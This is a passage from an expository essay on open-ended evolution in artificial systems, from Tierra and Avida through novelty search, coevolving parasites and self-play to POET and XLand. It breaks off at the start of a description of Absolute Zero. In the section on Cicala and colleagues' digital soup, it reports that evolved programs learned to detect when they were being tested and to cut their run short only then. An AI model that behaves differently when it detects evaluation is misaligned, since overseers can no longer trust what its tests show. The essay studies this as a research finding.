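In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a system he started with a single 80-instruction program in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program could only copy itself, and Ray deliberately set no other goal. He argued that selection by preset criteria "can never be as creative as natural selection", because freely evolving programs would find ways to exploit one another that no programmer would think of.

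A program in Tierra finds its way around its own code by searching outwards for the nearest matching pattern of instructions. If its own code lacks that pattern, the search can end in a neighbour's code, which it can run but not overwrite. Because of this, parasites soon evolved that had lost their copying instructions and used a host's. Hosts then evolved immunity, and "hyper-parasites" evolved that took processor time from other programs.

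Programs that copied themselves without help also became shorter. Ray (1995) lists the code of one with only 22 instructions. Its copying loop takes six steps per instruction, so it copies the whole program in 132 steps. The same loop would need 480 steps to copy the 80-instruction ancestor.

Shorter programs only copied themselves faster, but using another program's copying code was a new capability. It evolved without being specifically rewarded because the programs had become part of one another's environment.

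The evidence that novelty then slowed comes mainly from measurements of complexity. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated a program's complexity as the number of its instructions that affected its behaviour when he paired it with other programs. He gave longer programs proportionally more processor time so that length was no disadvantage. Over six billion executed instructions, program length rose from 80 to as much as 526, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion steps had a complexity of only 34.

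Standish concedes that the run was not especially long. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* reports a further experiment that also found no open-ended growth. The paper suggests measuring the complexity of the whole ecosystem instead, because a network of organisms can become more complex while its members become simpler. The RNA hosts and parasites in droplets followed roughly that pattern.

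These measurements could also miss a new ability that needs few instructions, as parasitism does. Still, Standish says people have long recognised that Tierra isn't open-ended, probably because its programs quickly exhaust what a simple environment offers. Ray later tried to enrich the environment by running Tierra across the internet, but had not achieved growing complexity when Standish wrote. Tierra has no explicit score. None of this evidence shows whether late programs would outcompete early ones or do better at any other task.

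### Avida: a complex function and its stepping stones

Avida, another system of self-copying programs, lets researchers reward particular tasks with extra processor time. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* criticises this as something added from outside to keep evolution from stagnating, because Avida's programs, unlike Tierra's, did not interact directly. (Later versions of Avida can include coevolving parasites.) But explicit rewards also let researchers test which rewards a complex ability depends on.

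Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Its descendants could earn processor time by reading strings of 32 binary digits and outputting the correct result of any of nine logic functions. The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which gives 1 wherever two strings have the same digit and 0 elsewhere.

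The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, which gives 0 where both digits are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires at least five NAND operations. Here is one way to do it, with the short strings X = 0011 and Y = 0101:

| Step | Operation | Result | Function performed | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X NAND Y | 1110 | NAND | 2 |
| 2 | X NAND step 1 | 1101 | OR_N | 4 |
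| 3 | Y NAND step 1 | 1011 | OR_N | no further reward |
| 4 | Step 2 NAND step 3 | 0110 | XOR | 16 |
| 5 | Step 4 NAND step 4 | 1001 | EQU | 32 |

Every intermediate result is the answer to a simpler function on the list, so a program could earn a reward before it could perform the complete calculation. Because the rewards multiply, a program that performed all nine functions would get about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

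Lenski and colleagues ran each population for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations and varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they produced more variants, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. The middle row combines 36 different reward lists, and EQU evolved at least once with each of them. No single simpler function was essential, but the populations needed some of them to evolve EQU.

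In one successful population, the line of descent from the ancestor to the first program that performed EQU had 111 mutational steps. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half. One of those two, step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, and the next step produced EQU.

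Counting only the rewards, step 110 halved the program's processor time. Step 111 multiplied that time by 32 for gaining EQU and divided it by 4 for losing AND, so the two steps together increased it fourfold. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the first EQU program, it could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation in the step just before it. A rule that immediately discarded every program worse than its parent would have blocked these routes.

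Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions that the complex function EQU could build on. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their reply is a good defence of Darwin's explanation of complex organs, which was their subject, but it also means that selection for EQU alone was not enough to produce it.

The researchers left the route to EQU open, but they supplied stepping stones by rewarding a chosen set of related functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The bacteria in the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) had no such set of rewarded functions, and the *gltA* mutation that prepared them for citrate use spread for an unrelated reason.

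Avida's programs gained new capabilities as their fitness rose, but the experiment gives no evidence that these capabilities carried over to anything outside the list of rewarded tasks. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it also destroyed at least one simpler function.

### Lists of related tasks

In 2006 Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak reported a similar dependence on simpler goals in a model that evolves logic circuits. Suyama and Sato reran a modified version and described the process in *Investigation into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape through Evolutionary Logical Circuits* (2020). The computer starts with a NAND circuit and randomly wires existing circuits together. It keeps a new circuit that meets or comes close to a preset goal, or does the same job as an existing circuit with fewer parts. The circuits it keeps become components for later ones.

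In the rerun, which had 16 goals ranging from NOT to an eight-digit adder, inventions came in bursts. Once a circuit met a goal, the computer could use it to build many others, but invention slowed when those uses ran out. The simulation ended when the computer had met every goal, so it couldn't test whether invention would have continued without new goals.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, and did not supply one that could copy itself. When two programs met, the computer joined their code, ran it, and split the result into two again. Code that happened to copy itself over its partner could spread, and self-copying programs reliably appeared.

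The researchers also rewarded programs for calculating a polynomial, a formula such as *x*² + *x*. A program that passed a test on three inputs had up to a 100% chance of being selected to meet another program, compared with 30% for one that failed. In one setup, the whole population worked on a single polynomial. In another, the researchers divided the population into 32 groups, each with its own polynomial, and in 5% of meetings they drew the selected program's partner from the entire population.

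In separate runs for each of the 32 polynomials, the undivided population solved at most 15 of the simplest. The divided population solved many more, even with only 1/32 as many programs for each task. Its groups solved only formulas for straight lines when they were completely isolated, but too much mixing between them also worsened the results.

Partial credit for numerically close answers made no significant difference. This makes sense because a program that always outputs 50 is nearly right when the answer is 49, but is no closer to calculating squares. A score that rises gradually therefore doesn't guarantee that the intermediate programs are useful steps toward the goal.

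Cicala and colleagues also tried giving the whole population one task at a time, from a set they had supplied. On quadratic and cubic formulas, an order based on which solutions had descended from which in earlier evolutionary runs worked better than a simple order from easy to hard.

In this system, code that evolved for one task could help a population evolve a solution to another. This carry-over was limited, because the tasks were all polynomials and the code usually had to evolve further. The researchers note that 32 bytes leave little room for more complex solutions.

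One ability that evolved was not on the list. When the researchers penalised programs for taking many steps during the test, a minority of runs produced programs that could usually tell a test from a meeting. The computer stored the test input in a place that always held zero during meetings, and these programs stopped early only if the value there wasn't zero. Selection can therefore favour an unlisted ability that helps a program earn a listed reward or copy itself.

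### A ceiling that longer runs passed

Evolving programs can run out of new tasks that earn rewards. In the Avida population that the researchers traced, the line of descent had all nine rewarded logic functions from step 306 onwards, so no additional function could earn a reward. The programs could still become better at copying themselves.

Wiser, Dolson and colleagues, in *The Boundedness Illusion* (2018), used a longer list of 77 logic functions and rewarded each up to ten times in a program's life. They ran ten populations for 200,000 generations and fitted the logarithm of fitness with the two kinds of formula used for the LTEE, a hyperbolic formula with a ceiling and a power law without one.

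The formula with a ceiling fitted much better in all ten populations. Its advantage on a standard measure called BIC ranged from 3,150 to 17,224, and a difference of more than 10 counts as very strong support. Those figures probably overstate the evidence, because the researchers recorded fitness every 20 generations and measurements that close together aren't independent.

The researchers then took the most common program from each population and used it to start ten new runs of another 200,000 generations. In 17 of these 100 runs, fitness passed the predicted ceiling. They came from five of the original populations:

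| Original population | Predicted ceiling, in doublings of fitness | Highest fitness reached, in doublings | Runs that passed the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1003 | 53.2 | 59.0 | 3 of 10 |
| 1006 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 2 of 10 |
| 1007 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 2 of 10 |
| 1008 | 47.2 | 56.2 | 4 of 10 |
| 1009 | 48.5 | 73.0 | 6 of 10 |

Population 1009's fitness had stayed nearly constant for more than 100,000 generations. Soon after the restart, fitness in one of its new runs rose about a millionfold (20 doublings) in a few rapid jumps. The prediction would have been very different if these jumps had come slightly earlier.

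Fitness rises this abruptly in Avida because a single new function can double it. These jumps make smaller improvements hard to see on the same graph. One run looks flat even though its fitness rose more than 35%, a sizable gain compared with the roughly 60–70% that the LTEE bacteria gained in 50,000 generations.

The result shows that an early plateau is weak evidence of a permanent limit, even when the statistical fit is excellent. But it doesn't show that fitness can rise forever. Most runs stayed below the predicted ceiling, and Wiser and colleagues acknowledge that a best possible program must exist when programs don't change one another's tasks.

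The list also limits the number of rewards to 770 (77 functions, ten times each). If each reward doubles fitness, together they could double it 770 times, while the highest fitness in the new runs was about 75. The populations therefore still had much room to improve, but they could never get a reward for a 78th function. The fitness curve also doesn't show how many new capabilities they gained, because repeating an old function could bring as large a reward as performing a new one.

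### A million generations on one problem

William Langdon, a computer scientist at University College London, has run some of the longest experiments on one fixed problem. He uses *genetic programming*, in which the computer scores programs and breeds new ones from them, so the programs don't copy themselves. Each program is a tree of operations. The lowest branches supply numbers, each higher point combines the results from below, and the top, or root, gives the output. To make a new program, the computer replaces a branch of one tree with a branch from another.

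In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved programs to solve the six-digit multiplexer, a problem with a perfect answer. Two of the six binary input digits determine which of the other four the program should output. Programs score one point for each of the 64 possible inputs they get right, so none can score above 64. Over 100,000 generations, some programs grew to more than 100 million parts, and at times the whole population had the same score. The runs did not appear to evolve reusable building blocks.

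Evolution has more room for small improvements when the score is continuous. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) evolved programs for up to a million generations to match a sixth-degree polynomial. The largest programs had more than two billion instructions, compared with almost 400 million in their earlier *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019). The populations kept finding improvements, but the depth of the program trees, up to 20,000 levels, limited their progress.

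*Evolving Open Complexity* (2021) explains why depth matters. A mutation can affect the score only if its effect passes through every operation between it and the root, and many operations lose information. For example, if a mutation changes a branch's result from 1 to 3 and the next operation adds 100 million, the change disappears because the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers rounds both sums to 100,000,000.

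If a change has a 90% chance of surviving each level, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten levels but only about 1 chance in 38,000 of surviving 100. Most mutations in a very deep tree therefore have no effect on its output, so selection can't act on them. This makes the programs robust but greatly slows their evolution. The paper proposes building large systems from many shallow programs side by side, with most mutations within 10 to 100 levels of the environment that determines the programs' score.

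In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs that were lists of instructions instead of trees to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a chaotic sequence of numbers. The runs reached 100,000 generations and programs of four million instructions, and hundreds of improvements typically still appeared in their later stages. The long, successful programs were again robust to most mutations. But almost all of their instructions moved information around without losing it, so information loss at every step can't fully explain their robustness.

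In both the polynomial and the Mackey-Glass runs, the score kept rising for a very long time. Langdon and Banzhaf call the improvements on the polynomial "continued innovation", but a program that matches the same curve more closely is doing the same task better. The scores are therefore not evidence that the programs gained a new capability, or that they could fit a different curve without further evolution.

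## Fixed goals compared with changing goals and with none

Langdon's populations evolved toward one polynomial for up to a million generations, but a run like that can't show whether another goal would have produced more new capabilities. To test this, researchers have changed the goal and kept the rest of the system the same, in experiments with logic circuits, simulated robots, self-copying programs and coloured creatures in an artificial world.

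### Switching between related goals

In *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), Kashtan, Noor and Alon simulated populations that started from random genomes and counted the generations each population took to reach a given goal. The goal stayed the same in some runs and switched back and forth in others.

In one example, the goal switched between two tasks for an evolving population of circuits. Each circuit was built from NAND gates and had four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*. XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

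- Goal 1: (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*)
- Goal 2: (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)

The goal changes every 20 generations. A perfect circuit for goal 1 gives the wrong answer for eight of the sixteen inputs under goal 2, so its score drops sharply at each switch. But both goals need the same two XOR calculations, and a circuit that keeps these separate can adapt by changing a few connections at the end. Goals that share sub-problems like this are called *modularly varying goals*.

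For the hardest logic circuits, evolution was about 95 times as fast when switching between such goals as when keeping one goal (standard error 45). Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, report that the speed-up grew with difficulty, roughly as the fixed-goal time to the power 0.7. So if one goal takes 1,000 times as long as another when the goal is fixed, its speed-up is about 126 times as large, and it takes only about eight times as long with switching.

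Switching between unrelated goals speeds up evolution much less reliably. According to the 2009 paper, random goals usually disrupt evolution and rarely speed it up. The 2007 results for the hardest circuits were more mixed: one scheme with random goals sped up evolution 45-fold, and another was slower than a fixed goal. In other simulations, on NK landscapes, populations also evolved faster toward a fixed goal than toward switching ones.

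### Why switching can help

Kashtan and colleagues (2009) explain part of the speed-up with a model that they can solve exactly. In its smallest version, a system turns two input numbers into two outputs. The first output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. Goal 1 requires this output to be 1 when the inputs are 1 and 1, so *a* + *b* must equal 1. Goal 2 requires it to be 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, so *a* − *b* must equal 1. Large values of *a* and *b* also have a small cost, with weight ε. Leaving out a constant, this output's contribution to fitness under goal 1 is

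−(*a* + *b* − 1)² − ε(*a*² + *b*²).

Many pairs satisfy goal 1, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The pair with the smallest penalty is (½, ½), which mixes the two inputs. The population moves uphill in fitness at a speed proportional to the slope. It quickly reaches the line of pairs that satisfy the goal, but then moves slowly along it, because only the small penalty makes one pair on the line better than another. With ε = 0.01, it approaches the best point on the line about 200 times more slowly than it approached the line.

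If the two goals alternate rapidly, the population responds to the average of the two fitness formulas, which is

−(*a* − 1)² − *b*² − ε(*a*² + *b*²).

This slope is steep in every direction, so the population moves straight toward a point close to (1, 0), the only pair that satisfies both goals. It moves about 100 times as fast as the fixed-goal population moves along its line. The solution is also modular, because the first output now depends only on the first input.

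In the model, the fixed-goal population finds a correct solution almost at once but takes much longer to find the most efficient one. The model therefore explains how switching goals can move a population across a near-plateau. The 2007 simulations suggested that switching can also free a population from a local peak, but the model can't explain how because it has no local peaks.

Modular designs tend to disappear when the goal stops changing. In the model, the modular solution carries twice the penalty of the mixed one, so a population with only one goal returns to mixing its inputs.

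While goals keep switching, the benefit can extend to new tasks. *Facilitated Variation* found that organisms that had evolved under switching goals were better prepared for new ones, provided these were related to earlier goals. The book chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes a similar experiment by Reisinger and Miikkulainen, in which the target changed from one symmetrical binary string to another. The population evolved links between positions that favoured symmetrical strings, and it found later targets faster. In both cases, past selection helped only with new tasks that followed the same pattern as earlier ones.

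### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, removed the goal altogether. Their *novelty search* favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, whether or not this brings them closer to solving a problem. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze, where it works as follows:

1. Let a robot run for 400 time steps and record where it ends up. This position is the description of its behaviour.
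2. Measure the distance from this position to the end positions of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots.
3. Average the distances to the *k* nearest positions. This average is the robot's novelty. The experiments used *k* = 15.
4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, add the robot to the archive permanently.
5. Breed new robots from those with the highest novelty.

The archive keeps the population from returning to places it has already explored. The comparison runs also used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections, but each robot's score was 300 minus its final distance from the goal.

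A small invented maze shows how that objective can mislead the search. The start is 10 units directly below the goal. A blind alley leads up from the start and ends 2 units below the goal, while the only real route begins by going 10 units to the left. Three earlier robots in the archive stopped in the alley, 2, 3 and 4 units below the goal. With *k* = 2, new robots would get these scores:

| Where the new robot stops | Distance to goal | Objective score | Novelty |
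|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 290 | 6.5 |
| End of the blind alley | 2 | 298 | 0.5 |
| First bend of the real route | 14.1 | 285.9 | 11.9 |

The objective ranks the robot on the real route last, even below one that never moved. Such an objective is *deceptive*, because the score falls along the path to the goal. Novelty search ranks the same robot first, because no earlier robot stopped where it did.

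Lehman and Stanley built two mazes with blind alleys near the goal and ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run. In the harder maze, robots had to move much further away from the goal before they could reach it. They also ran NEAT with random scores to check that novelty search was more than random wandering.

| Selection | Medium maze: runs that succeeded | Hard maze: runs that succeeded |
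|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, selection for closeness needed about 56,000 robots on average to find a solution, and novelty search needed about 18,000. In the hard maze, selection for closeness did no better than chance. Novelty search solved that maze with the same networks and mutation settings, so the failure must have come from the closeness score.

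Novelty search always rewards a robot for ending up far from where others have ended up, so it has a fixed criterion but no fixed destination. The endpoints that score well change as the archive of earlier endpoints fills. Lehman and Stanley compare this to coevolution, since each robot's score depends on the others.

However, a closed maze limits where a robot can stop. The program lowers the threshold for entering the archive by 5% whenever 2,500 robots in a row fail to meet it, so 14 such periods would halve it. The search can then keep counting robots as novel for smaller and smaller differences. The robots did evolve the ability to get through their maze, but the experiment didn't test them in any other.

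### Objections to novelty search

Whoever runs novelty search has to define what counts as behaviour, and the definition can determine whether the search succeeds. In a 100-digit version of the trap, all 1s is the best string, but every other string scores higher the fewer 1s it has. If the behaviour is the number of 1s, there are 101 behaviours, and a population that starts at all 0s can reach all 1s in 100 steps, each of them novel. If the behaviour is the whole string, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> behaviours, and novelty search is little better than trying them all.

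The short description works here because it happens to fit the problem. If the best string were an arbitrary one with fifty 1s, it would share its description with about 10<sup>29</sup> others. After the search found any of them, nothing would direct it toward the rest. The experimenters described each robot by where it stopped, which also fitted the problem because the task was to reach a particular place.

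Lehman and Stanley accept that the novelty measure must suit the problem, but they point out that an objective must too. They don't claim that novelty search is easier to set up. In response to the worry about endless possibilities, they argue that most tasks restrict what a candidate can do, so many different networks end up doing the same thing.

That reply is convincing for a walled maze but less so for their other example, evolving a checkers player against a world-class opponent. They suggest rewarding players for losing in new ways until one wins. If a player has just three choices at each of 30 turns, there are about 200 trillion ways to play, and most of them probably lose. Reaching a win would depend on finding a description that groups these games usefully.

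Novelty search also doesn't reward improving a solution once it has found one. A robot that reaches the goal faster than another gets no extra credit, because both stop in the same place. When the score rises all the way to the goal, a fixed objective has the advantage because it uses the score, which novelty search ignores. *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes strong selection on a precise score as effective for many well-defined engineering problems, but often harmful to creativity.

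Lehman and Stanley therefore propose combining novelty search with an objective. One hybrid would find rough solutions through novelty and then refine them with the objective. Another would switch to novelty when the search for the objective gets stuck. A later family of methods, *quality diversity*, typically keeps the best-scoring candidate of each behavioural type. In the four-digit trap, such a method could keep 0001 as the best string with a single 1, even though 0000 scores higher. It could then move through 0011 and 0111 to 1111, which a population at 0000 can't reach through steps that each raise the score.

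### Parasites that remember

Coevolving opponents can also keep changing what succeeds. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues tested this in Avida in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014). In earlier Avida experiments, the logic function EQU had evolved only when simpler functions also earned rewards. The 2014 experiments started with programs that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. A program obtained resources by performing any of nine functions, and harder functions earned no more than easier ones.

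In half of the runs, the researchers added parasites. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. A host could escape by switching to a function that the parasites couldn't perform.

Zaman and colleagues measured the complexity of each host's hardest function as the smallest number of NAND operations needed to perform it, from one for NOT to five for EQU. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Average complexity rose slightly even without parasites, which the researchers attribute to a random walk away from the minimum, but it rose faster and much further with parasites. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, hosts ended up with less complex functions than hosts that kept theirs.

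Parasites don't automatically have this effect. They had it here because individual parasites often came to perform four or five functions, including ones that hosts had abandoned. Zaman and colleagues call this a "memory" of earlier hosts. Hosts therefore had to evolve functions the parasites had not yet met, and these were usually harder. Without this memory, hosts could have alternated forever between NOT and the equally simple NAND, with the parasites always one step behind.

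Several further experiments support this explanation:

- **One mutant at a time.** The researchers picked one resistant host, then one parasite that could infect it, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This removed the diversity that gave parasites their memory, and hosts became no more complex than without parasites.
- **Frozen parasites.** Hosts faced an unchanging mix of parasites taken from the middle of an earlier run. They became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than those with coevolving ones.
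- **Replayed parasites.** The mix changed as it had in an earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did. The result was again in between.

A changing environment was therefore not enough to produce the full effect, and the parasites also had to respond to their current hosts. The replay result is weaker evidence for this, because hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 runs, compared with 12 in the original experiment. But the populations with frozen parasites also fell short of the full effect, and hosts drove the parasites extinct in only three of those 49 populations.

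Coevolution with parasites also produced hosts in which more than ten times as many single mutations exchanged one function for another. These hosts were better at evolving to escape parasites, but most still performed only one function. A lineage that gained EQU had usually replaced a simpler function with it.

EQU can also evolve under a fixed set of rewards. In the earlier Avida experiment, which gave larger rewards for harder functions, many populations evolved it without any parasites. In the parasite comparison, programs without parasites gained no advantage from evolving EQU because the reward for NOT was just as large. Parasites made complex functions advantageous without a researcher ranking them.

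Complexity eventually levelled off even with parasites. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that could perform only EQU, average complexity fell at first and then settled at about the same level as in runs that started with NOT.

### Chromaria

Parasites create new tasks by blocking old ways of succeeding. Organisms can also create new ways to succeed, as trees did for giraffes. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose that evolution can't be open-ended without such opportunities. Theirs is the second of four conditions:

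1. Individuals must meet a *minimal criterion* before they can reproduce, and meeting it must not be trivial.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting this criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Their possible size and complexity must have no limit in principle.

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail test. Every individual that passes may reproduce, however narrowly it passed, so a lineage can try an unusual way of life without beating its rivals. Soros and Stanley argue that ranking individuals risks blocking promising paths, because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others. They also think no human could write enough tasks to keep evolution going indefinitely, so the organisms themselves have to supply them.

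To test the second condition, they built Chromaria, a flat world with coloured borders and a white interior. Each creature has a coloured body, a neural network and sensors that detect the colours around its front end. It starts in the centre and has one chance to "plant" itself in a place that matches its colours.

The program sorts the pixels of the creature's body and of its sensor field into eight colours, then adds up the differences between each colour's share of the body and its share of the field. The creature passes if the total is less than 1. An entirely blue creature on ground that is 60% blue and 40% white has a total of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it passes. If the ground were half blue and half white, the total would be 1 and the creature would fail.

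Successful creatures stay in place and take turns producing offspring rather than competing on score. At first, only the borders offer colourful places to plant. Creatures that come later can plant on the bodies of earlier ones, so a creature with a new colour creates a new kind of place to plant. In the control runs, creatures couldn't sense one another, so they had only the original borders and background.

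Soros and Stanley ran five standard and five control populations in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions. In every standard run, creatures spread into new areas and new colours appeared, but this happened in none of the control runs. In one world with magenta and blue borders, mostly black creatures, which had not existed at the start, formed a ring around the centre.

The researchers also recorded each creature's position at ten moments and calculated how much these positions varied across the run:

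| Border colours | Creatures can't sense one another | Creatures can sense one another |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue | 380 | 1,273 |
| Magenta and blue | 625 | 1,579 |

Some of this difference follows from the design, because the control creatures had fewer places where they could succeed. A greater variety of paths also isn't the same as a series of new capabilities, since finding a matching colour in a new place may need little more than the old ability to find one. The result comes from one artificial world, so it can't prove that the second condition is necessary everywhere, and the experiment didn't test the other three.

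### Mass extinctions

Environmental change can also wipe out most of what has evolved. *Open-ended Neuroevolution* describes experiments by Joel Lehman and Risto Miikkulainen (2015) on whether this helps the survivors' descendants evolve. In the simplest experiment, each individual occupies a cell on a 401-by-401 grid and has a heritable probability that its offspring will move to a different cell. Moving to a new cell represents adapting to a new way of life, so a higher probability means greater evolvability.

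Without extinctions, the population gradually filled the grid with a mixture of fast and slow movers. In other runs, an extinction about every 2,500 generations left only five individuals, chosen at random. Fast movers spread to more cells before the next extinction, so their lineages were more likely to have a survivor. For example, if fast movers occupy 90% of the cells, there is a 59% chance that all five survivors are fast movers (0.9<sup>5</sup>). In a snapshot taken after one extinction, individuals were on average about 50% more evolvable than those in a population without extinctions.

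Lehman and Miikkulainen found a similar effect in simulated two-legged walkers controlled by neural networks. They classified each walker's behavior by where it ended up after 15 seconds. Extinctions cut the number of occupied places to five, but the population recovered faster after later extinctions and eventually filled more places than a population without extinctions.

These runs selected walkers for novelty, so they don't show that extinctions would help a population stuck on a fixed objective. Survivors near the same local peak could climb it again. The advantage also depends on having many empty places to fill, which favors lineages that change quickly over those that do any one thing well.

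### Static tasks and misleading scores

In the experiments with circuits, symmetrical strings and NK landscapes, researchers changed the goal from outside. In novelty search, Avida and Chromaria, the rule for who reproduces stayed the same, but changes in the population changed what it took to satisfy it. Chromaria's control runs stagnated because they lacked new ways to meet the minimal criterion. The fixed criterion alone can't have been the cause, since the runs that spread used the same one.

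A static task doesn't always stop progress. Under the same scoring rule, selection for closeness to the goal solved the medium maze in every run but failed in 37 of 40 runs on the hard one. The mazes differed in whether small improvements in the score led toward the exit. Under a static score, a population can therefore stall long before it reaches the goal if the necessary intermediate steps score badly. If those steps score well, the population can reach the goal, but after that it can gain only by doing the same thing better.

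## Self-play and self-made tasks: a fixed rule with a moving test

A task can stay challenging if success means beating an opponent that is also learning. In *self-play*, an AI system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The goal is always to win, but the opponent improves whenever the system does, so winning takes more and more skill.

The win rate is a poor measure of progress, because a player facing its own copy wins half of the decisive games however strong it is. Suppose each version wins 60% of its games against the one before. If strength lies on a single scale, as the Elo rating system in chess assumes, the tenth successor would beat the original in 98% of games. But if the versions play rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again, each wins every game against its predecessor and the fourth is identical to the first. Only a comparison with a fixed reference can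 show whether the players are improving, as with the yeast types that displaced one another in a circle.

### From board games to hide-and-seek

In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started from random play and the rules of a game. It surpassed the strongest existing programs in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In a later 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6. The same learning method worked for all three games, but the team trained a separate network from scratch for each, so skill at one game did not carry over to another. AlphaZero is strong evidence that a fixed rule can produce superhuman ability, but only within a single game.

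At OpenAI, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, gave learning agents a world with more to do in it. Two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated area with movable boxes, ramps and randomly placed walls. Hiders gain a point at each time step if all of them are out of sight and lose a point if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite. The hiders also have time to prepare while the seekers can't move. Nobody earns anything for touching a box or a ramp, but the agents learned to use both:

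| Games played (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Chasing and running away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building shelters from boxes and locking them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers | Climbing into the shelters with ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the edge of the area first |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climbing onto a box from a locked ramp and riding it to the shelter |
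| Later | Hiders | Locking every box before building |

Each strategy changed what the other team had to do. For example, ramps became useful only once the hiders had shelters. Several of these strategies are new capabilities, since the early agents could not build or climb.

The sequence ended there, and Baker and colleagues think the agents will probably not get beyond these six stages because the range of strategies in this world is "inherently bounded". They had expected the fourth to be the last. Box riding was possible only because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. The simulator therefore determined which unexpected strategies were available and when they ran out. When the researchers varied the layout less from game to game, fewer of the six stages appeared.

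Baker and colleagues then retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five other tasks in the same simulator, and compared them with networks that had no earlier training and agents that had learned by seeking out rarely visited situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, such as locking a box and then returning to the starting point. They were slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than the networks with no earlier training, although shelters had been the hiders' main defence. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately. So although hide-and-seek is good evidence that competition can produce new capabilities, it is weak evidence that those capabilities transfer to other tasks.

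### POET and XLand

Another way to move the test is to change the world along with the agents. In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues at Uber introduced POET, which pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. The program repeatedly makes new courses by altering existing ones. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones. It also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

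These exchanges sometimes helped a walker escape a local peak. On flat ground, one walker had learned to shuffle along on one knee. POET moved a copy to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. Its upright descendant then returned to the flat course and outperformed the shuffler. POET also produced walkers for courses so hard that training on them from scratch failed.

A way of walking carried over from one course to another built from the same gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. That short list of obstacles also limited how long POET could continue. In a 2020 follow-up, the original system almost stopped producing new courses that its walkers could solve, while a version with a richer terrain generator kept producing them for longer.

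DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the goal as well as the world. Its games combine simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight, in three-dimensional worlds with different terrain. The agents in the final generation each played about 700,000 different games, which the training program chose to suit their current ability. Without further training, they then earned at least some reward on nearly all of the games held back for testing, which included versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

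Of the systems trained entirely in simulation, XLand provides the best evidence of general capability, because its agents could act sensibly under rules they had not seen before. But earning some reward is a low standard, and the new games recombined familiar objects and conditions. The agents learned only to move around and handle objects in one simulator. AdA learned in a later version of the same environment, and its novelty eventually began to level off.

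### Language models that write their own exercises

Programs and mathematical problems offer a much wider range of tasks than boxes and ramps. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single language model both set programming exercises and solve them:

1. The model writes a short Python program and an input for it.
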